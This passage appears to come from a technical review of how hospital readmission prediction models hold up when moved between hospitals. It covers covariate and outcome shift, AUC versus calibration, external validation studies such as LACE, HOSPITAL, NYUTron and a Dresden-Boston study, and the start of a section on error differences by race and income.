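Admission policy can cause either covariate shift or outcome shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that selection changes only $p(x)$ if it depends only on the recorded inputs. If it also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome, $p(y \mid x)$ changes too. The strict hospital in the asthma example selected patients this second way, so its patients without asthma had a higher risk than those at the community hospital, which is outcome shift. Asthma was also twice as common among the strict hospital's patients, which is covariate shift.

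### Splitting a rise in error

When a model's error rate is higher at the target hospital, some of the increase may come from a different mix of patients and some from different risks among similar patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources.

Let $\ell$ be the error on one patient, for example 1 if the model wrongly marked the patient as returning or not returning, and 0 if it was right. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be averages over the source and target hospitals' patients. For patients with inputs $x$, the error rate at hospital $d$ is

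$$Z_d(x) = E_d[\ell \mid X = x],$$

where $d$ is 0 for the source and 1 for the target. A hospital's overall error rate is the average of these rates over its own patients, so $E_0[\ell] = E_0[Z_0]$ and $E_1[\ell] = E_1[Z_1]$. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting $E_1[Z_0]$, splits the change in error, $E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell]$, into two parts that add up to it:

$$\text{covariate part} = E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0], \qquad \text{outcome part} = E_1[Z_1 - Z_0].$$

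The added term, $E_1[Z_0]$, is the error rate of an imaginary hospital with the target's mix of patients and the source's error rate for each kind of patient. In this invented example, the only input is whether a patient is frail:

| | Share frail | Error, frail | Error, others | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital | 30% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| Imaginary hospital | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
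| Target hospital | 50% | 36% | 14% | 25% |

The source's overall error rate is $0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 16\%$, and the other two rates are calculated the same way. Error rises by 9 percentage points from source to target. Covariate shift accounts for 4 of them (from 16% to 20%), because the target has more frail patients and the model errs more often on frail patients. Outcome shift accounts for the other 5 (from 20% to 25%), because the error rate is 6 points higher for frail patients and 4 points higher for the rest in the target than in the source.

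The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. Changing the error rates first and the mix second would attribute 4.6 points to outcome shift and 4.4 to covariate shift. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain differences in income between groups.

A harder problem is that $Z_0(x)$ does not exist for a kind of patient the source hospital never treated. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore measure outcome shift only on a shared mix of patients, with weights proportional to

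$$\frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)}.$$

This gives the most weight to kinds of patients that are common at both hospitals and none to kinds missing from either. In the frailty example, the shared mix is 39% frail, and outcome shift is 4.8 points.

The outcome term measures a change in error, which can differ from the change in risk. A model that predicts a 30% readmission risk for a group may mark everyone in it as not returning. If the group's readmission rate falls from 30% to 10%, the model's error rate for the group falls by the same amount. The outcome term counts this as an improvement, even though the predicted risk is now three times too high.

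### How an unrecorded cause becomes outcome shift

Outcome shift can occur even when illness and treatment work the same way at both hospitals, if their populations differ in a way the records leave out.

Take a group of patients with identical records. In this second invented example, those who are not in financial hardship have a 10% risk of readmission, and those who are have a 25% risk. These risks are the same at both hospitals, and neither hospital records hardship. It affects 20% of the group at the source and 60% at the target, so the readmission rates are

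$$\text{source: } 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 13\%,$$
$$\text{target: } 0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 19\%.$$

A model trained at the source hospital predicts a readmission rate of 13% at the target hospital, where the actual rate is 19%. It therefore underestimates readmissions by 60 for every 1,000 discharges. Training on more patients from the source hospital would not help, because it would only make the 13% estimate more precise.

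At the source, the model's 13% prediction was 12 points too low for people in hardship and 3 points too high for everyone else. Because the second group was four times as large, the errors cancelled out and the model looked well calibrated. At the target, most patients are in hardship, so the model underestimates the risk for most patients.

With $u$ for the unrecorded cause, the general formula is

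$$p_d(y \mid x) = \sum_u p_d(u \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,u).$$

The last factor has no subscript $d$ because it is the same at both hospitals. The left-hand side still differs between them whenever $u$ affects the outcome and is more common at one hospital among patients with the same records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes outcome shift between racial and other groups in this way. It treats the shift as the result of an unobserved cause that is more common in some groups than in others, not as a direct effect of group membership, and points to differences in social conditions as a reason why groups' health differs.

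Hardship probably affects the inputs as well, for instance by leading people to use the emergency department more. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that if a hidden cause affects both inputs and outcome, a change in how common that cause is can alter $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ at once. Only the relationships within each level of the hidden cause stay the same, and nobody can see those in the data.

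*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables make outcome shift common in tabular data, whereas in image recognition the shift is mostly in the inputs. Unlike a photograph of a cat, which usually contains everything needed to label it, a patient's hospital record leaves out much of what determines whether the patient is readmitted.

A recorded variable may not mean the same thing everywhere. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) took a model that predicted whether people in Nebraska had public health insurance and applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because of outcome shift, a change in how the model's inputs relate to the outcome. Annual income contributed most to that shift. They suggest this may be because the cost of living differs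 between the two states, so the same income buys different amounts.

If both hospitals recorded hardship, the error in the example would disappear. The model would learn risks of 10% and 25%, and its predictions at the target would average 19%. The difference between the hospitals would now be in $p(x)$, where the model could account for it. This works only if hardship carries the same risk at both hospitals and the source has enough patients in hardship to learn from.

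An imperfect record of hardship may correct only a small part of the error. Suppose a marker, such as insurance type, correctly classifies 80% of the people in hardship and 80% of the others. At the source, only half of the marked patients would be in hardship, so the model would learn a risk of 17.5% for marked patients and 10.9% for the rest. Its average prediction at the target would be 14.6%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap between 13% and 19%. Recalibrating the model on the target's own outcomes could correct the average without any marker, but it would not identify the patients in hardship.

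### When a different mix of patients does harm

Covariate shift on its own need not make a model's predictions wrong. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves this for a model $f$ that predicts the right risk for every kind of patient at the source. He measures the miscalibration for patients with inputs $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = |f(x) - P(Y=1 \mid X=x)|$$

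and averages it over a hospital's patients. If $\xi(x)$ is zero for everyone at the source, then a target with the same $p(y \mid x)$ and no new kinds of patient merely takes a different average of zeros.

The proof requires the model to predict the correct risk for every combination of inputs. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, call that condition unrealistic in practice. An ordinary calibration check is much weaker because it only compares each predicted risk with the average outcome of the patients given that prediction. Suppose the true risk is 10% for patients with kidney disease and 20% for patients with heart failure, but a model predicts 15% for both. If the two groups are the same size at the source, 15% of patients return and the model passes the check. At a target where 80% have heart failure, 18% return, but the model still predicts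 15%. Both diagnoses were in the source's records, so a better model could have avoided the error without any data from the target.

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no choice of its parameters would reproduce the true risks. Fitting such a model yields an approximation that suits the source's patients but may be poor for the target's. One remedy is to weight each source patient by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, so that the kinds of patients more common at the target count for more. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) attributes this idea to Shimodaira (2000) and notes that a model that can represent the true risks does not need it.

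Dockès and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different age distribution. Models did worse when the training group was younger or older than the test group. Weighting helped a simple linear model but harmed a flexible one. The flexible model did better than the linear one whether or not the groups differed in age.

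A simple model is not necessarily safer to use at a new hospital. The LACE readmission index gives 5 points for any Charlson comorbidity score of 4 or more. If risk keeps rising above 4, LACE will underestimate readmissions at a hospital where many patients score 8 or 9, even if patients with the same illnesses have the same risk everywhere.

A flexible model can still fail for kinds of patients who were rare at the source hospital. Suppose 20 of the source's 2,000 patients have a particular illness and a true readmission risk of 20%. By chance alone, 1 to 7 of them might be readmitted, so the model could learn a risk as low as 5% or as high as 35%. This error hardly affects the overall results at the source, where 1% of patients have the illness, but it matters a great deal if 20% of the target hospital's patients have it.

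*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a general version of this. For a large class of models that can represent the true risks, it proves that ordinary fitting on source data finds the best predictor for the target as the number of source patients, $n$, grows. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

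$\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much an average source patient reveals about each of the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much predictions at the target depend on them. $\operatorname{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a model that estimates one risk per patient group, the trace is the sum of each group's share at the target divided by its share at the source. With two groups and identical hospitals, the trace is 2. If one group makes up 1% of patients at the source and 20% at the target, the trace is about 20.8, so equal accuracy requires roughly ten times as many source patients. Weighting cannot make up for a group that the source lacks, such as women in Dockès and colleagues' example of an all-male dataset.

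Covariate shift can also raise the error rate of a model whose predicted risks are all correct, because some patients are harder to classify than others. If a model predicts that no patient will return, it is wrong about 30% of patients with a 30% risk and 10% of patients with a 10% risk. The 4 points attributed to covariate shift in the frailty example could have arisen this way, in which case no change to the predicted risks would remove them.

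Feng and colleagues trained a readmission model on the general patient population of a large safety-net hospital, then applied it to the hospital's patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. The heart failure patients were an unusual group, as more than 80% reported current or past substance use. The model may have fitted them badly, or their readmissions may have been nearly unpredictable from the 20 variables it used. Splitting the drop in accuracy into covariate and outcome shift cannot distinguish between these explanations.

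### Why AUC and calibration can disagree

Researchers who test a model at a new hospital usually report its AUC rather than an error rate. The AUC can fall even if the predicted risks are accurate, and it can stay the same when they are wrong. In the hypothetical hospitals below, half the patients have a lower risk and half have a higher one.

| | True risks | Predicted risks | Overall rate, predicted | Overall rate, observed | AUC |
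|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Target with higher risk for everyone | 14% and 39% | 10% and 30% | 20% | 27% | 0.66 |
| Target with more similar patients | 15% and 25% | 15% and 25% | 20% | 20% | 0.58 |

At the source, the returning patient has the higher predicted risk in 42% of pairs, and the two patients tie in another 47%. Counting each tie as half a pair gives the AUC of 0.66.

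At the target hospital where everyone's risk is higher, each patient's odds of returning are one and a half times what the model predicts. This could happen if the area had few clinics. The order of patients ranked by risk stays the same, so the AUC barely changes, but the model predicts only three quarters as many readmissions as actually occur.

Tests of models for other conditions show the same problem. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUC was 0.708 where it was developed and 0.718 in an outside group, but the outside patients' odds of inflammation were only about 35% of what the model predicted. That group had just 100 patients, and the true AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*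 reports that a thyroid cancer model had an AUC of nearly 0.90 on outside data, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

At the target with more similar patients, every predicted risk is correct, but the AUC falls to 0.58 because the patients' risks vary less. If everyone there had a 20% risk, even a perfect model would have an AUC of 0.5. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) suggests reading the AUC of a risk model as a measure of how widely risks vary in a population.

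A lower AUC in a new population could result from a more uniform case mix or a worse model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give an example of a model with a single input and an AUC of 0.740. The AUC fell to 0.641 when they halved the spread of the input and kept every predicted risk correct. It also fell to 0.641 when they restored the spread but halved the input's true effect, which made the predictions too extreme.

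The two effects can also cancel out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) reports simulations in which an input had two thirds of its original effect in the new population but one and a half times the spread. The AUC stayed at 0.92. It was 0.96 when outcomes were simulated from the model's own predicted risks, which made the predictions correct for those patients.

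They then applied this check to real data on patients with brain injuries. A model with an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it scored between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of them it scored 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from that study's case mix, so its predictions were probably sound. In another it scored 0.72, slightly better than in the original trial but below the 0.77 expected from that study's case mix.

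van Amsterdam argues that when a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, a change in case mix should alter the AUC and leave calibration alone. When a model infers a disease from its symptoms, the AUC should hold and calibration should change. In a review of heart disease models, changes in AUC did vary about eight times as much for models that predicted future events as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models, and the review had no figures on calibration.

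Readmission fits van Amsterdam's first case poorly, even though it is a future event, because many of the usual predictors do not cause it. An emergency visit three months ago does not itself send a patient back to hospital; the visit and the readmission both result from the patient's illness and access to care. In his framework, a model that relies on such shared causes can get worse in both AUC and calibration when those causes become more or less common.

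## What happened when readmission models were moved between hospitals

A readmission model moved to another hospital could lose discrimination, calibration, both or neither. Researchers have tested such models on other hospitals' patients for more than a decade. Nearly every study reports an AUC for the target hospital, but fewer check calibration, and very few measure how the two hospitals' patients differ.

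### Paper scores in other countries

The HOSPITAL score's AUC of 0.72 in its international test combines the patients of nine hospitals. Donzé and colleagues also give results by country:

| Country | Hospitals | Discharges | Avoidable readmissions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 78,921 | 10.6% | 0.72 |
| Canada | 1 | 11,041 | 7.4% | 0.78 |
| Israel | 1 | 17,608 | 9.0% | 0.68 |
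| Switzerland | 1 | 9,495 | 5.5% | 0.68 |

The score ranked patients by readmission risk most accurately at a Canadian hospital, one of only two community hospitals in the test. It did clearly better than chance at every hospital.

The risk score's percentages would have transferred less well between hospitals. Across the nine hospitals, 5.8% of patients in the low-risk band had a potentially avoidable readmission. At the Swiss hospital, in Bern, the overall rate was 5.5%. Applying the international percentages there would overestimate the average risk whatever the mix of patients, because even if every patient were low-risk, the average prediction would be 5.8%. If Bern's patients fell into the three risk bands in the same proportions as patients across the nine hospitals, the average prediction would be 9.7%. Donzé and colleagues' regression doesn't show this overestimate because it includes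 a separate term for each hospital, which adjusts for differences in their baseline risk.

The HOSPITAL score's developers validated it mostly at large university hospitals, but it did even better at a smaller hospital. *The HOSPITAL score as a predictor of 30 day readmission* reports an AUC of 0.77 and acceptable calibration at Memorial Medical Center, a 507-bed community hospital in the American Midwest. That hospital had no separate oncology service and classed every admission as urgent, so two of the score's seven items were the same for every patient. A later trial protocol, *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*, says the score has been validated in nearly 200,000 patients at 16 hospitals in five countries.

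LACE has held up about as well among general adult inpatients. Its AUC was 0.68 in both Ontario and Maryland. Donzé and colleagues cite 0.70 for Singapore, where Tan, Low and colleagues tested it on patients at Singapore General Hospital (*Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, 2013). Longer scores do not necessarily transfer better to new hospitals. The 12-item PAR-Risk Score reached an AUC of only 0.605 among 5,985 internal medicine patients at a Swiss teaching hospital, according to *External validation of the PAR-Risk Score to assess potentially avoidable hospital readmission*.

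Both LACE and HOSPITAL did poorly with very old patients in Taiwan. *Assess the Performance and Cost-Effectiveness of LACE and HOSPITAL Re-Admission Prediction Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied them to 87 hospital stays by 57 home-care patients in Taipei, whose average age was 87. LACE had an AUC of 0.598 and HOSPITAL 0.691. Because there were only 22 readmissions, the plausible range for LACE ran from 0.49 to 0.70, so it may have been useless or may have worked as well as in Ontario. *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* (Sun, Chou and colleagues, 2022) tested both scores on a much larger group of 1,509 geriatric ward patients in Taichung, with a median age of 82, 233 of whom were readmitted. Both scores had an AUC of 0.59, and neither exceeded 0.62 in any subgroup.

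These results are weak evidence that the scores fail in Taiwan, because the patients may have been too alike for a high AUC. The Taichung patients stayed a median of 10 days, which is worth 5 LACE points, and their average score of 11.1 was in the high-risk band. Two of the HOSPITAL items were the same for all of them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same was true at Memorial Medical Center. Neither Taiwanese team compared its AUC with the one expected from case mix, a check that Nieboer and colleagues made for brain-injury models.

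The studies also didn't all test exactly the same score. Sun and colleagues counted admissions over six months instead of a year. El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues (2017) report in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* that a Toronto hospital had to modify LACE to use it in real time.

The outcome being measured can also change when a model is moved. As *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission* points out, LACE's developers contacted patients 30 days after discharge, so they could learn of readmissions to other hospitals, which HOSPITAL's developers could not. Changes like these, rather than differences between patients, may explain some of the variation in AUC between hospitals.

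Commercial models can reach new countries before anyone has tested them there. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, offers a Risk of Unplanned Readmission model. The model had been validated only in the United States when Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues set out to compare it with two other tools at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland (*External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*, 2021).

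### Manhattan and Brooklyn

All these studies took a finished score to another hospital. The NYUTron team instead trained the same kind of model on different hospitals' data, which tests more directly whether local data matter. Before fine-tuning, NYUTron is pretrained to fill in missing words in unlabelled clinical notes.

Jiang and colleagues compared two hospitals in the NYU Langone system, Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and NYU Langone Hospital–Brooklyn. They pretrained one version of the model on Manhattan notes, one on Brooklyn notes and one on notes from all four hospitals in the system. They then fine-tuned each version separately on Manhattan and Brooklyn readmissions and tested it on later notes from both, repeating every combination five times.

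In both Brooklyn and Manhattan, the model had a higher AUC when it was fine-tuned on local readmissions than on the other site's, whichever notes it had been pretrained on. The Brooklyn result is stronger evidence that local data helps, because Manhattan's labelled dataset was 2.6 times as large (296,519 notes against 113,275).

The source of the pretraining notes mattered less. Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with a model pretrained partly on notes from the University of Florida. NYUTron did better when both had 1,000 labelled examples from New York. With all 392,336 examples, they performed about equally, with NYUTron scoring 0.799 and the other model 0.801. Enough local examples of readmission seem to make up for pretraining on another state's notes.

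### One model for four hospitals

A health system may prefer to run a single model at all its hospitals. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built such a model, ClinicLLM, from NYUTron's pretrained weights. They fine-tuned it on 161,773 admission notes pooled from four hospitals, then tested it on new patients admitted between July and December 2021. They also fine-tuned a separate version on each hospital's notes.

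| | Notes for fine-tuning | Readmission rate | AUC, shared model | AUC, own model | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 102,275 | 14.8% | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Hospital 2 | 51,545 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hospital 3 | 4,502 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Hospital 4 | 3,451 | 14.4% | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

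The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed readmission rates among patients with similar predictions, so 0.42 means the model was off by 42 percentage points on average.

The paper does not name the hospitals, but the pretraining data for Hospitals 1 and 2 exactly match NYUTron's Manhattan and Brooklyn datasets. Hospitals 3 and 4 are therefore presumably NYU Langone's orthopaedic hospital and its Long Island hospital, though not necessarily in that order.

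The shared model ranked patients at Hospital 4 barely better than chance, even though its training data included notes from that hospital. Those notes made up only 2% of the total, which may explain the poor result. But the number of notes can't account for every difference between hospitals, because when Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still did better at Hospital 1. Unfamiliar wording is not a good explanation for the result at Hospital 4, because the language model predicted the words in that hospital's notes at least as well as those in the other hospitals' notes.

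The shared model's poor result at Hospital 4 may reflect the later time period as well as differences between hospitals. Its AUC there was 0.709 on a random sample of notes from the same years as the training data, and fell to 0.512 only on later patients. Either something changed at the hospital in 2021, or the random sample was too easy, perhaps because the model had been trained on other notes about the same patients.

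The later test at Hospital 4 was probably also small. If the hospital supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, the test included about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, and chance could shift the AUC by roughly 8 points in either direction (one point is 0.01). A shift of that size is too small to explain the gap with Hospital 1, but it could easily account for the 6-point gain from local fine-tuning.

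At the other three hospitals, using a model trained on the hospital's own data changed the AUC by less than 2 points. Calibration improved more, with the error falling by about 40% at Hospital 1 and by 70% at Hospital 3. The AUC alone therefore understates the benefit of local data there. Locality does not explain all of the shared model's poor calibration. Its error was 0.21 even at Hospital 1, which supplied most of the notes, and predicting the hospital's average readmission rate for every patient would have brought that error close to 0.

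ClinicLLM also gives a reason to attribute the poor Taiwanese results to the patients' age and illness. Its AUC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60, although the over-60s supplied about half of the training notes. The AUC also fell from 0.748 among patients with few other illnesses to 0.581 among those with the most. A high proportion of old, ill patients would therefore have lowered the AUC even if the model had stayed at the same hospital.

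### New York to Boston

Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1, NYUTron's successor, on NYU Langone notes and internet text. They then fine-tuned one copy on readmissions in New York and another on readmissions in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston dataset, and tested both on Boston patients. They fine-tuned and tested Llama, a general-purpose model of similar size, in the same way.

In tests at the Boston hospital, fine-tuning Lang1 on Boston data beat fine-tuning it on New York data by only 1.2 points. Llama did 2.5 points better when it was fine-tuned in New York. Jiang and colleagues think this is because New York had about ten times as many labelled examples, up to 362,259 against roughly 37,000. Lang1 had already learned from millions of clinical notes, so the smaller Boston set was presumably enough for it, while Llama needed more examples, wherever they came from.

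The 1.2-point gap could be due to chance, since the Boston test set contained only about 475 readmissions. It also understates the possible benefit of training on a hospital's own data, because the "Boston" copy of Lang1 was also pretrained on New York notes. Still, the result is encouraging for a model that moved between cities and from a general hospital population to intensive-care patients.

About 11% of the New York patients were readmitted, compared with 6% of the Boston patients, so a model fine-tuned in New York would probably predict too many readmissions in Boston. Jiang and colleagues report good calibration for Lang1 on its New York tests, but in Boston they compared AUCs, which don't measure whether the predicted percentages are accurate.

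### Dresden and Boston, in both directions

Moving a model from one hospital to another can give a different result from moving one in the opposite direction. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*. They predicted returns to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving it, a narrower outcome than 30-day readmission. Their data covered 25,062 patients from surgical and anaesthetic intensive care at the university hospital in Dresden, Germany, and 94,458 records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The return rate was 7.8% in Dresden and 6.5% in Boston.

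The models used the length of the stay and 28 clinical features from its last 24 hours, mostly vital signs and blood tests. Bohlen and colleagues left out the reason for admission, medicines and treatments because they expected these to vary more between hospitals. Leaving them out should have made the models easier to move.

They compared six kinds of model. The simplest were logistic regression, which adds up a straight-line effect for each input, and a decision tree. Two additive models, called EBM and IGANN, allowed each input's effect to follow a curve. The most complex were boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network, which can also learn how inputs act in combination. In their home hospitals, the best models had AUCs of only 0.642 in Dresden and 0.646 in Boston. All six lost accuracy when they moved:

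| Move | Smallest loss of AUC | Largest loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden to Boston | 1.15 points (decision tree) | 9.56 points (neural network) |
| Boston to Dresden | 4.26 points (logistic regression) | 9.17 points (boosted trees) |

The boosted trees from Boston fell from 0.646 at home to about 0.554 in Dresden, losing nearly two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Bohlen and colleagues call readmission the most consistently transferable of the three outcomes they studied, the others being death and a long stay. That is fair if the loss is measured in points, since models of long stays lost as many as 20. But losing several points does more harm to a readmission model that starts at 0.65 than to the best models of death, which started near 0.89.

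Simpler models transferred better. Logistic regression had the best AUC at the target hospital in one direction and EBM in the other, while the neural network was usually the worst. For readmission, the pattern is less clear than the paper's general conclusion suggests. When Bohlen and colleagues ranked the six models from 1 (least accuracy lost) to 6, EBM averaged 4.0 and the neural network 4.6. EBM did well at the target hospital largely because it started with a higher AUC.

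This seems to conflict with the UK Biobank experiment of Dockès and colleagues, in which a flexible model beat a linear one even when the training and test groups differed in age. The kind of shift may explain the difference. In UK Biobank, one study had recorded everyone's data, and the experiment changed only the mix of ages. Between Dresden and Boston, the relation between the inputs and the outcome also changed, and a flexible model can learn more of the patterns that hold only at the hospital where it was trained.

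To see what had changed, Bohlen and colleagues plotted what the models had learned about each input. They show the plots for death and say those for readmission were comparable. Heart rate had much the same effect in both cities, but lower oxygen content in the air a patient was breathing went with a higher risk of death in Boston and a lower one in Dresden. The likely cause is that Dresden's staff recorded 21%, the figure for ordinary air, for patients who weren't on a ventilator. In Boston, the value was missing for 46% of patients. The blood protein albumin also had opposite effects in the two cities, although its average level was similar.

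Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from a mismatch of units. Dresden's published average for urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is 57% higher than Boston's (41.4 against 26.3), yet its average creatinine, which usually rises with urea nitrogen, is 25% lower. Dresden's column may contain urea, which some laboratories report instead and which weighs 2.14 times as much as the nitrogen in it. Dividing Dresden's figure by 2.14 gives 19.4, which fits its creatinine well.

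This does not explain why the complex models lost more performance than the simple ones, because both had learned the same opposite effects. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the complex models had also learned subtler patterns specific to each dataset.

### How much local data a hospital needs

A hospital with few records of its own has to decide whether to borrow someone else's. Bohlen and colleagues simulated this by giving models between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients. At each size, they trained one model on those patients alone and another on the same patients plus 55,832 from Boston. Beyond a certain number of local patients, the Boston data did more harm than good:

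| Model | Dresden patients needed | Time to collect them at Dresden's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 5 months |
| EBM | 1,250 | 1 year |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 | 3 years and 5 months |

These thresholds come from predicting death. Bohlen and colleagues report very similar results for readmission, but 500 patients would include only about 39 returns to intensive care, too few to learn much from. The thresholds also depend on how a hospital uses outside data. At 500 local patients, the combined training set had more than 100 Boston patients for each one from Dresden, and the local patients were given no extra weight. A hospital that started from a Boston model and adjusted it might still benefit from the outside data at larger numbers of local patients.

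Lang1 and Llama fit the same general pattern: the value of outside data depends on the model as well as the hospital. A model with less to learn needs fewer local patients before it can do without outside data.

### Does a steady AUC mean that the model still works?

Judged by AUC, most of these models performed reasonably well after being moved. HOSPITAL stayed between 0.68 and 0.78 in four countries, LACE hardly changed between Ontario, Maryland and Singapore, and Lang1 lost about a point between New York and Boston. The clearest failures have specific explanations: very old patients in Taiwan, a small and possibly specialised hospital in New York, and intensive-care measurements that staff recorded differently. On this reading, Wang and Zhu were too pessimistic when they wrote that readmission models often perform disappointingly on new records. Factors that predict readmission at one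 hospital, such as repeated earlier admissions, mostly predict it at others.

Hospitals use a model's predicted percentages as well as its ranking of patients. Suppose that Bern's patients were spread across the HOSPITAL score's risk bands in the same proportions as the international patients, and that the risk in every band was lower by the same factor. About 13% of Bern's high-risk patients would then be readmitted, not 22.8%. A hospital that assigned case managers to patients with a predicted risk above 20% would assign one to every patient in this group, though their actual risk would be below that threshold.

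Small differences in AUC can matter in practice. Bohlen and colleagues simulated assigning nurses to patients by predicted risk of death. With models that transferred less well, nurses' workloads were substantially mismatched, even where the difference in predictive performance looked modest.

These results are therefore most encouraging for a hospital that only wants to find its riskiest patients and has a fixed number of places to offer them. A hospital that uses a risk threshold or a stated percentage also needs to know how well the model is calibrated, which most of these studies don't report. Bohlen and colleagues chose the AUC partly because it can be compared between hospitals even when the models aren't calibrated. Where a study did measure calibration at each hospital, as Rahman and colleagues did, the differences were large.

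### Patients, treatment or record-keeping

Wang and Zhu put race and income first among the causes of locality bias. None of these tests isolates the effect of either. When a model moves between countries, the patients change, but so do the insurance, the clinics available after discharge, the doctors' habits and the record system.

The Dresden study at least shows that a model can fail when it is moved between groups of patients who look similar in the data. Their average age was 64 in both cities, 40% were women in Dresden and 43% in Boston, and the ranges of their measurements overlapped by more than 90%. Record-keeping clearly caused some of the changes in what the models learned. The inputs did not include race or income, so how much those factors contributed is unknown. The two hospitals' intensive-care units also admitted different kinds of patients.

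The New York studies come closer to isolating the effect of the patient population, because all four hospitals belong to one health system and share its electronic records. Their notes were also similarly predictable, which suggests that writing styles differed little. But an orthopaedic hospital treats different conditions from a general one, whatever population it serves. The Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals are a better comparison because both are large. Even there, the advantage of local fine-tuning could come from differences in patients, doctors or neighbourhood services.

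Moving a model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital changes both the patients' income and the care they receive, while comparing racial groups within Maryland or Florida mixes patients from different hospitals. A cleaner design would train a model on one group of patients and test it on another at the same hospital, with the same staff and records. Feng and colleagues did this at their safety-net hospital, but they singled out patients with heart failure, so their result concerns illness and not race or income.

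## How the errors differ by race, income and hospital

A model can have good average results at a hospital but work badly for some of its patients. Until recently, hardly anyone had checked readmission models for this. In 2022, Wang, Landers and colleagues examined LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the commercial Johns Hopkins ACG system using a checklist of 11 questions, on topics from the choice of outcome to how staff use the score. Researchers had tested these models in various hospital systems and countries, but no published test had compared results for Black and white patients.

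Without such figures, the checklist could only identify possible sources of bias. For example, ACG's developers used insurance claims, which show the prescriptions that patients collected. Many hospitals run ACG on their own records, which show every prescription a doctor wrote. Black patients collect a smaller share of their prescriptions, so the switch distorts their inputs more. Wang, Landers and colleagues thought LACE and HOSPITAL had the most potential sources of bias, partly because these models use so few inputs.

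### Ten million discharges in two states

Some of the same researchers later measured the errors. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, by Wang, Weiner and colleagues, used 1.9 million adult discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida from 2016 to 2019. Black patients accounted for 34% of the discharges in Maryland and 17% in Florida. Patients counted as low income if they lived in a ZIP code in their state's lowest income quartile.

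In Maryland, 12.8% of Black patients' discharges and 11.1% of white patients' led to an unplanned readmission. In Florida the rates were 17.1% and 13.9%. The gaps by income were similar, at 12.7% against 10.6% in Maryland and 16.0% against 13.6% in Florida.

The team marked patients as high risk if they scored at least 10 on LACE, or at least 5 on a version of HOSPITAL without its two blood tests, which the state data lack. They also turned CMS's readmission measure into a patient-level model that uses age and more than 100 other variables. They applied it only to CMS's "medicine" group, which excludes surgical, heart, lung and neurological patients, and chose the cut-off that best balanced false positives and false negatives. They tested this model with CMS's published coefficients, then refitted it on half of each state's medicine discharges and tested it on the other half.

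| Model and state | False negatives, white / Black | False positives, white / Black | False negatives, other / low income | False positives, other / low income |
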